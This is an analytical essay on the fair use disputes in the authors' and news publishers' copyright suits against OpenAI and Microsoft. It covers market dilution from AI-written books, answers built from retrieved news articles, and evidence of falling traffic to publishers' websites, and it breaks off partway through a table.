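The argument about lost visibility is a good one, because readers can't choose books they never see. Lost visibility would hurt a first novelist far more than John Grisham, whose readers search for him by name. But publishers know what their own books earn, and sworn sales figures would help the plaintiffs more than a warning would.

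The entertainment unions (ECF 2332) quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that, as the company's models improved, genre fiction authors would worry more "about us substituting for them on Amazon." A prediction from inside OpenAI is more persuasive than one from a union. It suggests that at least one person there thought the models would compete with novelists for readers, though it doesn't show that any novelist has lost a sale.

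One of those unions, the Writers Guild of America West, had already argued dilution in the *ROSS* appeal. With the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others, it told the Third Circuit that ROSS had caused harm through direct substitution, damage to the licensing market and dilution. Dilution was an odd argument to make in *ROSS*, since ROSS's search engine didn't generate any works that could flood a market.

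The economist Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, joined another brief for the plaintiffs (ECF 2438), according to Hendrix. His reputation may persuade Stein to take the brief seriously, but its forecast still isn't evidence.

One economic reason to care about dilution is that it could discourage writing. If a novelist expects cheap AI-written books to push her income below what she could earn elsewhere, she may stop writing, and readers would lose her next book. Copyright exists partly to prevent that. But an economist would also count the benefit to readers from lower prices and a wider choice of books, and the total benefit to society could rise even if authors lose money. Factor four is mainly about the market for the author's work, so a gain for readers wouldn't necessarily offset the author's loss.

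### The study of AI-written books

The most direct evidence of dilution is a study that the book plaintiffs can no longer use. Judge Stein's one-paragraph order of October 6 also struck a supplemental report by Michael Lasinski, another of the plaintiffs' experts, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).

Stein made no finding on the alleged funding conflict, which the plaintiffs and the researchers denied in sworn declarations. He granted the motion "without opposition" four days after the plaintiffs gave up the study, and his ruling did not affect their other evidence of market harm.

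The study, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examined 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, after excluding books with almost no sales. One of the five largest US publishers supplied the daily sales data. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, was one of the plaintiffs' experts, and Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia, was a co-author.

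The researchers ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and sorted the novels into three groups by how many passages it flagged. They then compared sales during each book's launch period (preorders and about the first 90 days).

| AI-written text detected | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
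| Up to 25% of passages | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% of passages | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On these figures, the average book in the last group earned about half as much as the average book with no detected AI text. But the last group's share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the spring of 2026. One of its books sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000. None of the 14,419 books came with a disclosure of whether AI had helped write it, so most buyers presumably did not know.

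That is good evidence that AI-written novels can find buyers. The evidence that they will flood the market is a little more mixed. The researchers followed 824 authors after their first AI-heavy book, and only 311 then released more books per month than before, though some of those published dozens a year.

It is much harder to tell whether the AI-written books took money from human authors. The researchers report that the number of released books in their sample grew 38-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew only about ninefold. But the sample began with only the books released in the first quarter of 2023, so the total would have grown thirteenfold by early 2026 even if the same number had come out every quarter. Most books also sell best when they are new, so average revenue per book would have fallen as the sample aged, with or without AI.

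Their launch-period comparison avoids this problem. In seven of the eight genre groups, books released in 2025 with no detected AI text earned less on average than such books released in 2023. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where earnings rose by 35 percent. AI-written books had entered that group last and spread least there, which the researchers take as a sign that the losses elsewhere weren't just part of a general decline.

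Dilution would produce that pattern, but the pattern depends heavily on one group of genres, and fantasy may have become more popular for unrelated reasons. Average earnings had also risen in 2024, when AI-written books were already spreading. The researchers call their comparisons observational and don't claim to show cause and effect.

The researchers found that AI-written books did relatively better in genres where more titles were available on Kindle Unlimited. This is plausible because subscribers can try an unknown author there without paying extra. But the sales data don't distinguish subscription reading from ordinary purchases, and they could not test the royalty pool mechanism directly.

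The study also has some bearing on whether the models needed existing books. The researchers searched for phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. These phrases made up 45 percent of the text in the 50 highest-earning AI-heavy novels, about 38 percent in the 50 highest-earning novels with no detected AI text, and 19 percent in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

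AI-heavy novels seem to reuse more of the distinctive language of older books. But self-published novels by humans are much closer to the AI novels than to the prizewinning ones, so the measure may partly reflect how formulaic popular genres are. It can't show that a model copied any particular book.

If the study had stayed in evidence, it might have been enough to send the question of dilution to a jury, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had many questions about it. It doesn't identify which company's model helped to write a book. It also covers almost no traditionally published books, so it can't show what AI has cost Grisham or Jodi Picoult. Chakrabarty and his co-authors contrast the study with earlier research based on short previews, which found that AI-written books received lower ratings and sold less well. The two findings are compatible, because books that sell badly can still do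 some damage if there are enough of them.

### Lawful competition

If Stein decides that this kind of loss doesn't count, better evidence of it won't help the plaintiffs. Authors Alliance (ECF 2328) calls dilution "ordinary competition" and argues that factor four covers only uses that replace protected expression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, ECF 2407) uses the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* romances. According to Kang, the EFF argues that if readers buy AI-assisted romances that don't infringe her copyrights, Quinn has no right to keep those books off the market.

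EFF is right about Quinn, but the plaintiffs can agree with it. Their complaint is that OpenAI copied their books to build a system that generates competing ones, and it doesn't require stopping anyone from selling a romance. Chakrabarty and colleagues make the same distinction, placing any liability in the "massive upstream copying" and not in the resulting books. It is harder to say whether a loss caused by lawful books can make the earlier copying unlawful.

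*Sega v. Accolade* is the closest precedent, and it favors OpenAI. The Ninth Circuit treated Accolade's games as legitimate competition for Sega's and noted that a customer could easily buy both. Judge Chhabria would presumably respond that AI can produce competing works on a much larger scale, since Accolade's engineers still had to make each game themselves.

*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, which binds Stein, also weighs against the Copyright Office's broad reading of "effect." The Supreme Court said that a parody, like a savage theater review, might destroy demand for the original without causing harm that copyright recognizes, so some effects on sales don't count. But a reader who buys an AI-written romance still wants romances, whereas the parody's audience may no longer want the song. *Campbell* doesn't settle whether a court can count sales lost to a new work that copies no expression.

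Authors Alliance also worries that the theory would affect more than AI, writing that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." Suppose a university copied 10,000 romance novels to build a searchable database of plots, and new writers used it to plan their own romances. Under a broad dilution rule, the university's fair use defense would weaken as those writers benefited more. Stein could avoid this by limiting the theory to enormous numbers of competing works, but he would have to set a threshold.

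Supporters of the AI companies have also made this argument in other cases. In the Mosaic litigation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026) argued that letting speculative harms affect fair use would obstruct beneficial uses of general-purpose AI. CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice (2026) told the same court that copyright is meant to promote progress, "not protectionism." In the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) described generative AI as a tool for human expression. This last point applies more strongly to a writer who uses ChatGPT to fix a difficult chapter than to one who releases a novel every week.

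### A collective harm and an individual right

In his summary, Sag calls dilution unpersuasive in theory and impossible to prove in practice. His more original objection is that dilution is a collective harm, while copyright gives each owner rights in particular works. If one thriller were removed from OpenAI's training data, the model would write thrillers just as well. Copying that book therefore caused almost no dilution, and the same is true of every other book in the collection, although together they may have given the model its abilities. Sag's brief cites research by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, who found that the outputs of diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, frequently can't be attributed to particular training examples.

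The objection fits the statute, which refers to the market for "the copyrighted work." It also has an uncomfortable result, because a company that copied a million books to produce a million rival books could argue that no single book made a difference, even though it might be liable for the lost sales if it had copied one book to produce one rival.

The rule about widespread conduct might help the authors, but it doesn't fit dilution perfectly. Courts usually apply it by imagining many people doing the same thing to one work, such as photocopying an article, whereas dilution involves one company doing something to a great many works. A class action wouldn't solve this problem, because it would let the authors combine their claims without changing what counts as harm to each book.

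Sag thinks a court could still count some losses from works that don't copy protected expression, if a company extracts information from a particular source and uses it to create a direct substitute for that source. For example, a travel guide might lose sales to an AI-written guide based on its hotel research. The publisher could identify its own book as the source, which a novelist complaining about the number of AI-written thrillers usually can't do. The news publishers' claim that ChatGPT reduces visits to their sites is closer to the travel guide example.

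### One author's thousand lost sales

Suppose a novelist sold 10,000 copies of her thriller last year and 9,000 this year. She earns $2 a copy, so she has lost $2,000. Suppose also, unrealistically, that somebody knows what happened to each of the 1,000 missing buyers:

- 100 bought an AI-written thriller that copied her plot and characters closely enough to infringe.
- 400 bought AI-written thrillers that shared only a genre with hers, and that a model could not have written well enough to sell without training on copyrighted novels.
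- 200 bought similar thrillers that a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could have written too.
- 300 bought thrillers by human authors or took up gardening.

Nobody in the case would count the last 300. The rest depend on the theory.

| View | Lost sales that count against training | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | None, because the 100 count only against the infringing thriller | $0 |
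| Authors Alliance and EFF | At most 100 | $200 |
| Sag | 100, plus any lost to a direct substitute made with information from her book | $200 or somewhat more |
| Dilution, limited to what the copying caused | 500 | $1,000 |
| Dilution from all AI-written thrillers | 700 | $1,400 |

Sag would leave out the 400 partly because her novel alone did so little to make those thrillers possible. A judge who accepted dilution could reply that OpenAI didn't copy her novel alone. The last two rows differ in whether Stein would make the authors show what a lawfully trained model could have done. He probably should, because otherwise they could blame the copying for losses they would have suffered anyway.

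The amounts in the table are relevant only to whether OpenAI has a fair use defense, and aren't the damages she would receive. If the defense failed, she could seek statutory damages far larger than her lost royalties. That is one reason OpenAI would rather have Stein exclude dilution as a matter of law than argue about its size.

This novelist can compare this year's sales with last year's. A debut author whose book went unnoticed among thousands of AI-written thrillers might have lost more, but she would have no earlier sales to prove it.

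## News publishers' case against answers built from retrieved articles

The news publishers complain, according to PPC Land's summary, that the companies built products that answer the questions readers used to bring to news sites. When ChatGPT fetches an article to answer a question, there can be a record of which page it requested and what answer the user received. The publishers can therefore object to retrieval without relying on market dilution, where harm is harder to trace. A novelist, for example, usually can't tell which AI-written thriller lost her a sale, or whether her own book contributed to it.

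### The News/Media Alliance and its co-signers

The News/Media Alliance represents more than 2,000 publishers, from large magazines to hyperlocal newspapers, according to a brief it filed jointly with the Association of American Publishers (2026) in the Mosaic case. The National Newspaper Association, the National Press Photographers Association and ProPublica joined its brief for the plaintiffs in New York (ECF 2373), according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI*. The announcement describes the suits as covering the use of news both to train AI systems and to "power real-time AI answers (RAG)."

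The Alliance has raised separate objections to retrieval since at least May 2024, when its general counsel sent the Copyright Office an appendix on the "additional risks" that retrieval poses to news, magazine and digital publishers (Smith, 2024).

The co-signers have somewhat different interests. The National Newspaper Association represents community papers, which rarely have staff to manage crawlers or negotiate with AI companies. Photographers lose viewers when readers stop at a text answer that omits their pictures. ProPublica lets other outlets republish most of its stories for free if they credit it, link to it and leave the text unchanged, so its support does not look like a demand for license fees.

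In their October 23 opposition, the plaintiffs object both to copying an article for the model to answer from, which they call grounding, and to showing the user an answer that contains too much of the article. Grounding could infringe even if the answer is lawful. According to PayAuthors, the publishers argue that grounding has the same purpose as the articles, which is to deliver news to readers, and that the companies copied whole articles.

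### Why winning on training would not settle retrieval

OpenAI defends training partly by arguing that no single article has much influence on the model and that most of the Times articles are old. Neither argument helps it defend retrieval, where Browse selects an article because it answers the user's question.

The two California decisions, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, don't settle whether answers built from retrieved articles are fair use, because they were about acquiring books and training on them. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times also argues the plaintiffs in those cases never showed that AI outputs competed with their products. Even the Justice Department's position may not protect these answers. As Lowenstein Sandler describes it, the government would protect training unless there is "a distinct use that substitutes for protected expression,"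 and an answer built from a retrieved article could be such a use.

The publishers say OpenAI had no justification for training on their articles because its own experts admit that the models could have learned to generalize without them. That argument doesn't apply to retrieval, since no model can report on last night's council vote without a source. But OpenAI then needs the same reporting that the newspaper sells, and the Associated Press and others license current news to AI companies.

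### *Fox News v. TVEyes*

The closest binding decision is *TVEyes*, from 2018. TVEyes charged businesses and government offices about $500 a month for its searchable archive of television broadcasts. Fox objected to the features that let subscribers watch, save and share its video, but not to the transcript search.

A trial judge in Stein's courthouse had ruled that letting subscribers watch the clips was fair use, but the Second Circuit reversed him, even though it found the service somewhat transformative. The amount used counted against TVEyes because news segments are short, so a ten-minute clip would probably give a subscriber everything Fox had broadcast on the subject. The court also found market harm, reasoning that TVEyes's success proved people would pay for this kind of access and that the revenue belonged to Fox. The court considered it irrelevant that TVEyes said it had asked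 Fox for a license and been turned down.

Like TVEyes, Browse finds the relevant part of a large body of news and delivers it to the user as part of a commercial service. But TVEyes played Fox's own footage, while ChatGPT usually rewrites what it finds. The court objected to TVEyes redistributing Fox's work, and a short answer in new words doesn't clearly do that.

*TVEyes* is probably the publishers' best precedent on retrieval, but OpenAI doesn't cite it in its brief in the news cases, and the Copyright Alliance cites it on only one page.

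An older Second Circuit case, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), concerned Comline's sale of English "abstracts" that rewrote Japanese business news. The court held that most of the abstracts infringed because they closely followed the originals' structure and their choice and order of facts, and it rejected Comline's fair use defense. OpenAI cites the case for the rule that anyone may restate facts. That reading is reasonable because the court cleared abstracts that took only facts, but the newspaper company won most of the case.

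### The fair use factors applied to an answer

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes Browse as "an interactive research tool" that finds pages, extracts facts and writes an original response with citations. Whether this purpose differs from a newspaper's depends on what the user asks. Asking ChatGPT to compare fifty sources on headphones, one of OpenAI's examples, produces something that no single article offers, but a user who asks what a judge decided this afternoon wants what a newspaper provides.

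OpenAI's brief reproduces a real exchange from September 2024 in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. Newspapers reported that, but the forecast came from a government agency. OpenAI wants one ruling for all these uses, but Stein may think they are too different for that.

OpenAI relies on *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003) to argue that a company may copy a work to extract its facts. The Seventh Circuit held that a software company couldn't use its copyright to stop a real estate business from extracting property data that local assessors had entered in the software company's program. The software company hadn't collected the data, whereas newspapers do their own reporting. That difference makes the publishers more sympathetic but doesn't give them a copyright in facts, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone doesn't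 create a copyright.

The second factor helps OpenAI because news is factual, but it shouldn't help much. The Second Circuit wrote in *Google Books* that the factual nature of news reports does not let others "freely copy and re-disseminate" them.

The third fair use factor depends on which copy Stein measures. OpenAI may receive a whole page, pass an excerpt to the model, and show the user a sentence or two. The publishers emphasize the first of these copies. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of wanting to copy entire articles freely. OpenAI emphasizes what the user sees, and *Google Books* supports it because the court there cared most about how much Google made available to the public. But a few words can be all that someone reading the news wants, and the court in *TVEyes* measured the clips partly by whether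 they satisfied the viewer.

On the fourth factor, market harm, OpenAI relies on the *Google Books* rule that a lost sale generally doesn't count if the reader skipped the book because a snippet supplied a fact. The Second Circuit's example was a student who learns from a snippet what year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio and no longer needs the book. OpenAI says the rule would protect Browse even if every AI company offered a similar service.

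That argument works only for answers that stick to facts. In July 2023, OpenAI briefly turned off an early version of Browse because it could display the full text of a page when a user asked for it. The publishers also point to tools that outsiders built on OpenAI's platform, including Bypass Paywall, Remove Paywall and Article Reader. Article Reader offered to extract the key points from a paywalled article. The tools show that some people wanted a way around subscriptions, but they are weaker evidence of how ordinary users treat Browse.

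### Links, crawlers and the comparison with search engines

OpenAI also says that its answers link to their sources. A link gives credit and may bring the publisher a reader, but it doesn't excuse copying. The news-monitoring service in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* linked to every story it excerpted and still lost on fair use. Its customers rarely clicked the links, and the judge concluded that the service substituted for the news rather than helping people find it. But Meltwater's excerpts used the AP's own opening sentences, so the case supports the publishers more strongly when an answer quotes an article than when it summarizes one.

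OpenAI argues that any publisher could have refused OpenAI's crawlers by adding two lines to a robots.txt file or by blocking the internet addresses OpenAI had published. It cites a Reuters Institute finding that 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking its crawlers by the end of 2023. That finding shows that many publishers knew how to refuse and that many objected. The plaintiffs reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they objected through their terms of use, their blocks and these lawsuits.

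The cases OpenAI cites on implied permission only partly support its argument. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a lawyer put 51 of his own works online. He knew that Google would store copies and knew which tag would prevent it, and he lost, which helps OpenAI. But in *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), the judge let a claim continue over copies that search engines kept showing after the author sued, because a lawsuit may itself withdraw an implied license. The Times sued in December 2023 and, on OpenAI's account, seems not to have blocked the browsing agent until some weeks later. It is hard to see how the newspaper consented to copies made after it had sued.

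Blocking OpenAI's agent may also not prevent most of the disputed copies. By OpenAI's count, nearly all of them are Bing snippets, which come from an index built by Microsoft's crawler. A publisher that blocks that crawler risks disappearing from Bing's ordinary search results. Bing lets websites shorten or suppress their snippets, but this can make their search results less appealing.

The publishers also allege that Microsoft secretly crawled the web for OpenAI and sold it a duplicate of Bing's index, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief* (2026). If that is true, publishers could not have blocked the crawler, because they didn't know about it. If OpenAI also used the index for its answers, it would struggle to compare Browse to a person looking something up.

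In the Google search antitrust case, the News/Media Alliance told the court that AI search companies other than Google must negotiate with publishers for content to use in retrieval. If so, publishers have some power to refuse OpenAI, which is slightly awkward for the Alliance in the OpenAI litigation. But the statement also supports the claim that a market for retrieval licenses exists.

OpenAI argues more broadly that search engines have copied nearly the whole web for decades, and that the news plaintiffs use web scrapers themselves. Jim Albrecht, a former Google news executive, joined a brief for the plaintiffs (ECF 2452), Hendrix reports. His support is notable because OpenAI's argument depends on its similarity to companies like Google. Publishers tolerated Google's crawler largely because search results sent them readers, and the comparison is weaker for a product that makes the visit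 unnecessary. Google itself now puts AI-written answers above many of its search results, so OpenAI can no longer point to a settled practice among search engines.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a town's only newspaper, the *Courier*, publishes a 900-word investigation into the closure of the Mill Street bridge. Its reporter spent three weeks getting inspection records from the county. A resident then asks ChatGPT why the bridge is closed.

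ChatGPT could reply with a link and the headline, "County Knew Two Years Ago That Mill Street Bridge Was Cracking." Or it could write two sentences: "The county closed the Mill Street bridge on Monday because inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. According to the *Courier*, engineers had recommended repairs two years earlier." Or it could retell the whole investigation in 700 words, keeping the reporter's order, scenes, comparisons and quotations but slightly changing the wording.

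| Answer | Words shown | What the reader still needs the *Courier* for | Closest precedent for the *Courier* | Likely ruling on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked headline | 11 | Nearly everything | None | Lawful |
| Two-sentence summary | 29 | The details | None that binds Stein | Probably lawful |
| Near-complete paraphrase | About 700 | The photographs | *Nihon Keizai* | Probably infringing and not fair use |

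Two recent rulings from the Manhattan court support the last two rows. In 2025, Stein dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over ChatGPT's abridgments because works aren't legally similar when they share only "general or underlying facts and ideas." Later that year, Judge Colleen McMahon let publishers including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic* pursue a claim against the AI company Cohere over summaries that allegedly followed their articles much more closely. She ruled only that the complaint was sufficient to proceed.

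The answer most likely to infringe may not be the one that harms the *Courier* most. Suppose 1,000 residents ask the question, and 300 would click through to the article from the headline, 50 from the summary, and 10 from the paraphrase. Showing the summary instead of the headline would lose the paper 250 visits, and showing the paraphrase instead of the summary would lose it another 40. With these invented numbers, most of the harm comes from the summary, which probably doesn't infringe.

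The publishers therefore also attack the copying behind the answer. ChatGPT could show the headline using only Bing's search result, but it would normally have to fetch the page to write either of the longer answers, and OpenAI would then have copied all 900 words. The copy made for the two-sentence summary is much easier to defend if Stein judges it by what reached the user, as the Second Circuit did in *Google Books*, than if he judges it by itself.

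### Sag's indirect substitution

Sag's proposed exception, "indirect expressive substitution," would give the *Courier* a way to count those 250 visits. It covers direct substitutes made with information from a particular work. The argument helps the publishers more in a brief that mostly favors OpenAI than it would in one from the Alliance.

The dilution theory fits retrieval much better than training. Sag's main objection to the theory is that nobody can connect the harm to one author's work. The *Courier* can make that connection because ChatGPT fetched its article, took the finding about the engineers from it, and named the paper in the answer. The plaintiffs also quote a passage from *Kadrey* in which Judge Chhabria suggested that news may be more vulnerable to indirect competition than other kinds of writing.

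The publishers would still have to show that the answer replaces the article. A resident who only wanted to know why the road was closed has no further use for the *Courier*, but someone who follows county politics might read the whole 900-word article. Evidence about what users do after reading an answer would help the publishers more here than evidence about their overall traffic.

*Google Books* is the larger obstacle. The court's reason was that nobody owns facts, which applies to new facts as much as old ones. That weakens any argument by the publishers that the *Courier* was the only source for its finding, while hundreds of books give the year of Roosevelt's illness. The court said only that such losses "generally" fall outside copyright, which leaves Stein some room, but he would be stretching that word if he used it to protect every exclusive story.

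### Competition and local news

The Open Markets Institute (ECF 2377) supports the news plaintiffs, arguing that unlicensed copying is a competition problem, as Kang reports. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, according to PPC Land, or roughly $4,000 each. An AI company that answers questions from those works without paying has a cost advantage over The Times and over AI developers that pay, such as Amazon.

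The Supreme Court once accepted a similar argument. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), a rival agency was rewriting the AP's reports and selling them to its own newspapers. OpenAI cites the case for the rule that nobody can copyright the news, but the AP won because the Court held that taking a competitor's fresh news was unfair competition. Later decisions have left little of that doctrine in force. In April 2025, Stein dismissed the unfair competition claims that The Times and the Daily News plaintiffs had based on it, so the Institute's point can now help only as part of the fair use analysis. It fits most naturally under factor four, where it again faces the rule that facts can't be copyrighted.

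America's Newspapers, a trade association, filed separately for the plaintiffs (ECF 2448), and the National Newspaper Association joined the Alliance's brief. OpenAI's account of Browse as a tool that combines many sources is harder to apply to small papers. An answer about a hurricane can draw on dozens of outlets and take little from each, but often only one reporter attends a county meeting. ChatGPT then has no other coverage to combine, so its answer is a shorter version of that reporter's story.

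## Figures on falling visits to publishers' websites

If readers settle for ChatGPT's shorter version of an article, the newspaper should get fewer visitors. The news plaintiffs say ChatGPT has cost them visits, and OpenAI says it hasn't. Many publishers have clearly lost visitors since 2024, but it is much harder to show how many of those visitors went to ChatGPT, or that copying was the reason.

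People on both sides often confuse different measures of traffic. Total visits count every visit to a site. Search referrals are visits that begin on a search engine. Click-through is the share of people who follow a link after seeing it in search results or a chatbot's answer. If Google sends a publisher fewer readers but the publisher's email newsletters bring in more, search referrals fall but total visits may not.

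### The associations and the plaintiffs

Digital Content Next (ECF 2325) surveyed its members, which include The New York Times, about search referrals in 2025. Nineteen companies compared their visits from Google over eight weeks in May and June with the same weeks a year earlier. The median decline was 10 percent overall, 7 percent for news brands and 14 percent for others. Digiday contrasted these results with a blog post by Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, who had written that outside measurements "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic."

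The survey is reasonable evidence that Google was sending these publishers fewer readers, though the publishers supplied the numbers themselves. It didn't measure ChatGPT's effect. When the parties filed their motions, the association's chief executive, Kint (2026), made a moral argument instead, writing in *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it* that "the ends can't justify the means."

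America's Newspapers (ECF 2448) asked the court to consider what the case means for local papers and their communities, according to Editor and Publisher's *America's Newspapers files amicus brief in OpenAI and Microsoft copyright litigation* (2026). The News/Media Alliance (ECF 2373) also represents many small papers. Small papers' losses are the hardest to measure. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, couldn't find enough data on individual readers even for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which have national audiences, and a county weekly would have far fewer readers in any sample.

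Redactions hide most of the traffic figures in the plaintiffs' own court filings. OpenAI quotes one of the publishers' experts on how traffic to The Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis has changed since ChatGPT's release, but the public version redacts the trends. PPC Land reports that Kint understood OpenAI to be arguing, in part, that The Times's traffic is up.

The publishers' brief cites the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, who said that in 2015 Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent back. By June 2025 the ratio was 18 pages per visitor for Google and 1,500 for OpenAI.

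That comparison doesn't measure lost visits. If OpenAI copied twice as many pages to train its next model, its ratio would double to 3,000 to 1 even if no publisher lost a reader. The ratio is better evidence that OpenAI gives publishers much less in return for copying than Google does, which weakens OpenAI's comparison of Browse with a search engine. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging AI crawlers, so it benefits when publishers worry about them.

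### Total visits

*Link economy breaks* (Fischer, 2026) cites data from the measurement company Similarweb showing that traffic to about 100 leading US news sites fell by roughly 30 percent between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, from about 68 million monthly visits to 47.6 million. The visit figures are probably averages per site, because Ziff Davis's publications alone receive hundreds of millions of visits a month, according to Judge Stein's *Opinion and Order* (2025).

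The fall looks larger because it is measured from a peak in November 2024, when Americans were following a presidential election. News traffic normally drops after an election. A comparison with an ordinary month, or with the same point in the previous election cycle, would be fairer.

A publisher's total visits can also stay the same while its costs rise, because it can buy traffic to replace visits it used to get free. Visits from paid search have risen 160 percent since 2023 because publishers are doing this.

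Bots can also distort counts of visits. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that people had viewed about 8 percent fewer Wikipedia pages in recent months than in the same months of 2024. It counts requests to its own servers, so it doesn't have to estimate visits from a sample. But it had been counting some bots as people, and it found the decline only after improving its bot detection and reclassifying traffic from March to August 2025. A newspaper with weaker detection could be losing readers without knowing it. The foundation blamed both generative AI and social media for the decline.

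### Referrals from search

In January 2026, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research center at Oxford, published a larger estimate of the decline than Digital Content Next's. It used data from Chartbeat, an analytics company, on about 2,500 sites. Visits to these sites from Google search fell 33 percent worldwide and 38 percent in the United States between November 2024 and November 2025. The November 2024 election probably explains some of the US decline.

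The best-known study of Google's AI summaries is by the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Their browsing included about 69,000 Google searches, 18 percent of which produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result 8 percent of the time when there was a summary and 15 percent of the time when there wasn't. They clicked a link inside the summary about 1 percent of the time. Columbia Journalism Review describes users as half as likely to click when there is a summary.

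Google, not Pew, chose which searches got a summary, and it may have shown them mainly for simple questions, where people were less likely to click anyway. A randomized study avoids this problem by showing summaries to people chosen at random. PPC Land mentions one that found AI summaries cut clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent. That is fairly close to the 47 percent gap in Pew's data, so the summaries probably caused most of that gap.

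Summaries can greatly reduce clicks on the searches where they appear and still have a modest effect overall. If they cut the click rate from 15 to 8 percent on 18 percent of searches, the average rate across all searches falls from 15 to about 13.7 percent, a loss of roughly 8 percent of clicks. That is close to the 10 percent decline that Digital Content Next found soon afterwards. With the same effect per search, summaries would have to appear on about 70 percent of searches to produce Chartbeat's 33 percent decline.

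### Clicks from a chatbot's answer

Chatbots send publishers far fewer readers than search engines do. In Similarweb's data for the top US news sites, monthly referrals from AI chatbots grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than 150,000 in 2026, compared with more than 10 million from traditional search. TollBit, which helps websites charge AI companies for access, found that AI search engines send about 96 percent less referral traffic than traditional search. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports that the Times cited that figure in its suit against Perplexity, another AI company.

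Low referrals don't by themselves show lost visits, because many people who ask a chatbot a question would never have opened a news site. To show a loss, the publishers need to know what those people would have done without the chatbot. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's head of intellectual property and content, gave them a little support when he said, according to Columbia Journalism Review, that "users increasingly like answers to be delivered quickly" rather than as a list of links. But users can prefer quick answers whether or not those answers copy protected material.

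Microsoft's internal comparison of Copilot with Bing is better evidence. The same company measured both products, and the comparison covered the websites of The Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis. Microsoft would have trouble disputing its own numbers, though it could argue that people ask Copilot different kinds of questions.

The Daily News plaintiffs also allege in their *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that on April 11, 2024, Copilot reproduced the full text of a two-day-old Orange County Register article without a prominent link to the newspaper's site. Because the answer copied the whole article, a reader would have had little reason to visit the site. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

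### Other causes of the decline

Publishers were losing visitors before ChatGPT could search the web. In the two years to the end of 2024, referrals to news sites from Facebook fell by 67 percent and those from X by 50 percent, according to Chartbeat data published by the Reuters Institute. A newspaper that relied on Facebook could therefore have lost a large part of its audience for reasons unrelated to AI.

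Google introduced its AI summaries across the United States in May 2024. OpenAI didn't open ChatGPT's web search to all users until early 2025. A fall in search referrals during 2025 could come from either, since a publisher loses a referral when someone stops at Google's summary or asks ChatGPT instead of searching on Google. Pew's study covers people who did search on Google, so the difference in clicks it found can't come from people switching to ChatGPT.

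Some publishers blame Google for the decline. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, has sued Google under antitrust law. According to the *Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review*, Penske says it let Google copy its pages in exchange for traffic. Google responds that its summaries lead people to search more and create new opportunities for websites.

ChatGPT was probably too small a source of news in 2025 to explain most of the decline. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries that year, only 7 percent of people, and 15 percent of those under 25, said they used AI chatbots for news in a given week. The survey is less relevant to Ziff Davis, whose readers often want product reviews or health information.

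Direct visits, from people who type in a site's address or use a bookmark, have fallen 25 percent since 2023, according to Similarweb. Google's summaries don't easily explain the drop, because these readers don't start with a search. Those who stopped visiting may be asking ChatGPT, watching news on video apps or following the news less. Chartbeat also found that people who do visit tend to read less. On desktop, the share of visits without scrolling rose from 36 to 40 percent between July 2024 and July 2026. Jill Nicholson, Chartbeat's marketing chief, thinks a changing mix of visitors may explain part of this, including more people arriving from newsletters.

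A study of Wikipedia by researchers at Columbia, MIT and Dartmouth used a better method to isolate ChatGPT's effect. According to Columbia Journalism Review, visits fell most for articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. A general loss of interest in Wikipedia would presumably have reduced visits to other articles about as much. The publishers could similarly compare visits to product specifications, which ChatGPT can easily supply, with visits to crosswords or photo essays, which it can't. Comparing similar articles on sites that blocked OpenAI's browsing agent and sites that didn't would test the effect of the copying itself.

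### From a lost visit to lost revenue

Ziff Davis doesn't usually charge readers. According to its complaint, as summarized in Stein's *Opinion and Order*, it earns much of its money from advertising and from commissions when readers buy products through links in its reviews. Fewer visits therefore reduce its income almost immediately.

Suppose a similar review site had 10 million visits a month in 2024 and has 7 million now. If every 1,000 visits bring in $20 from advertising and $10 from commissions, its monthly revenue has fallen from $300,000 to $210,000. Suppose also that somebody knows why each visitor stayed away.

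| What happened instead | Visits lost | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI summary answered the question | 1,500,000 | $45,000 |
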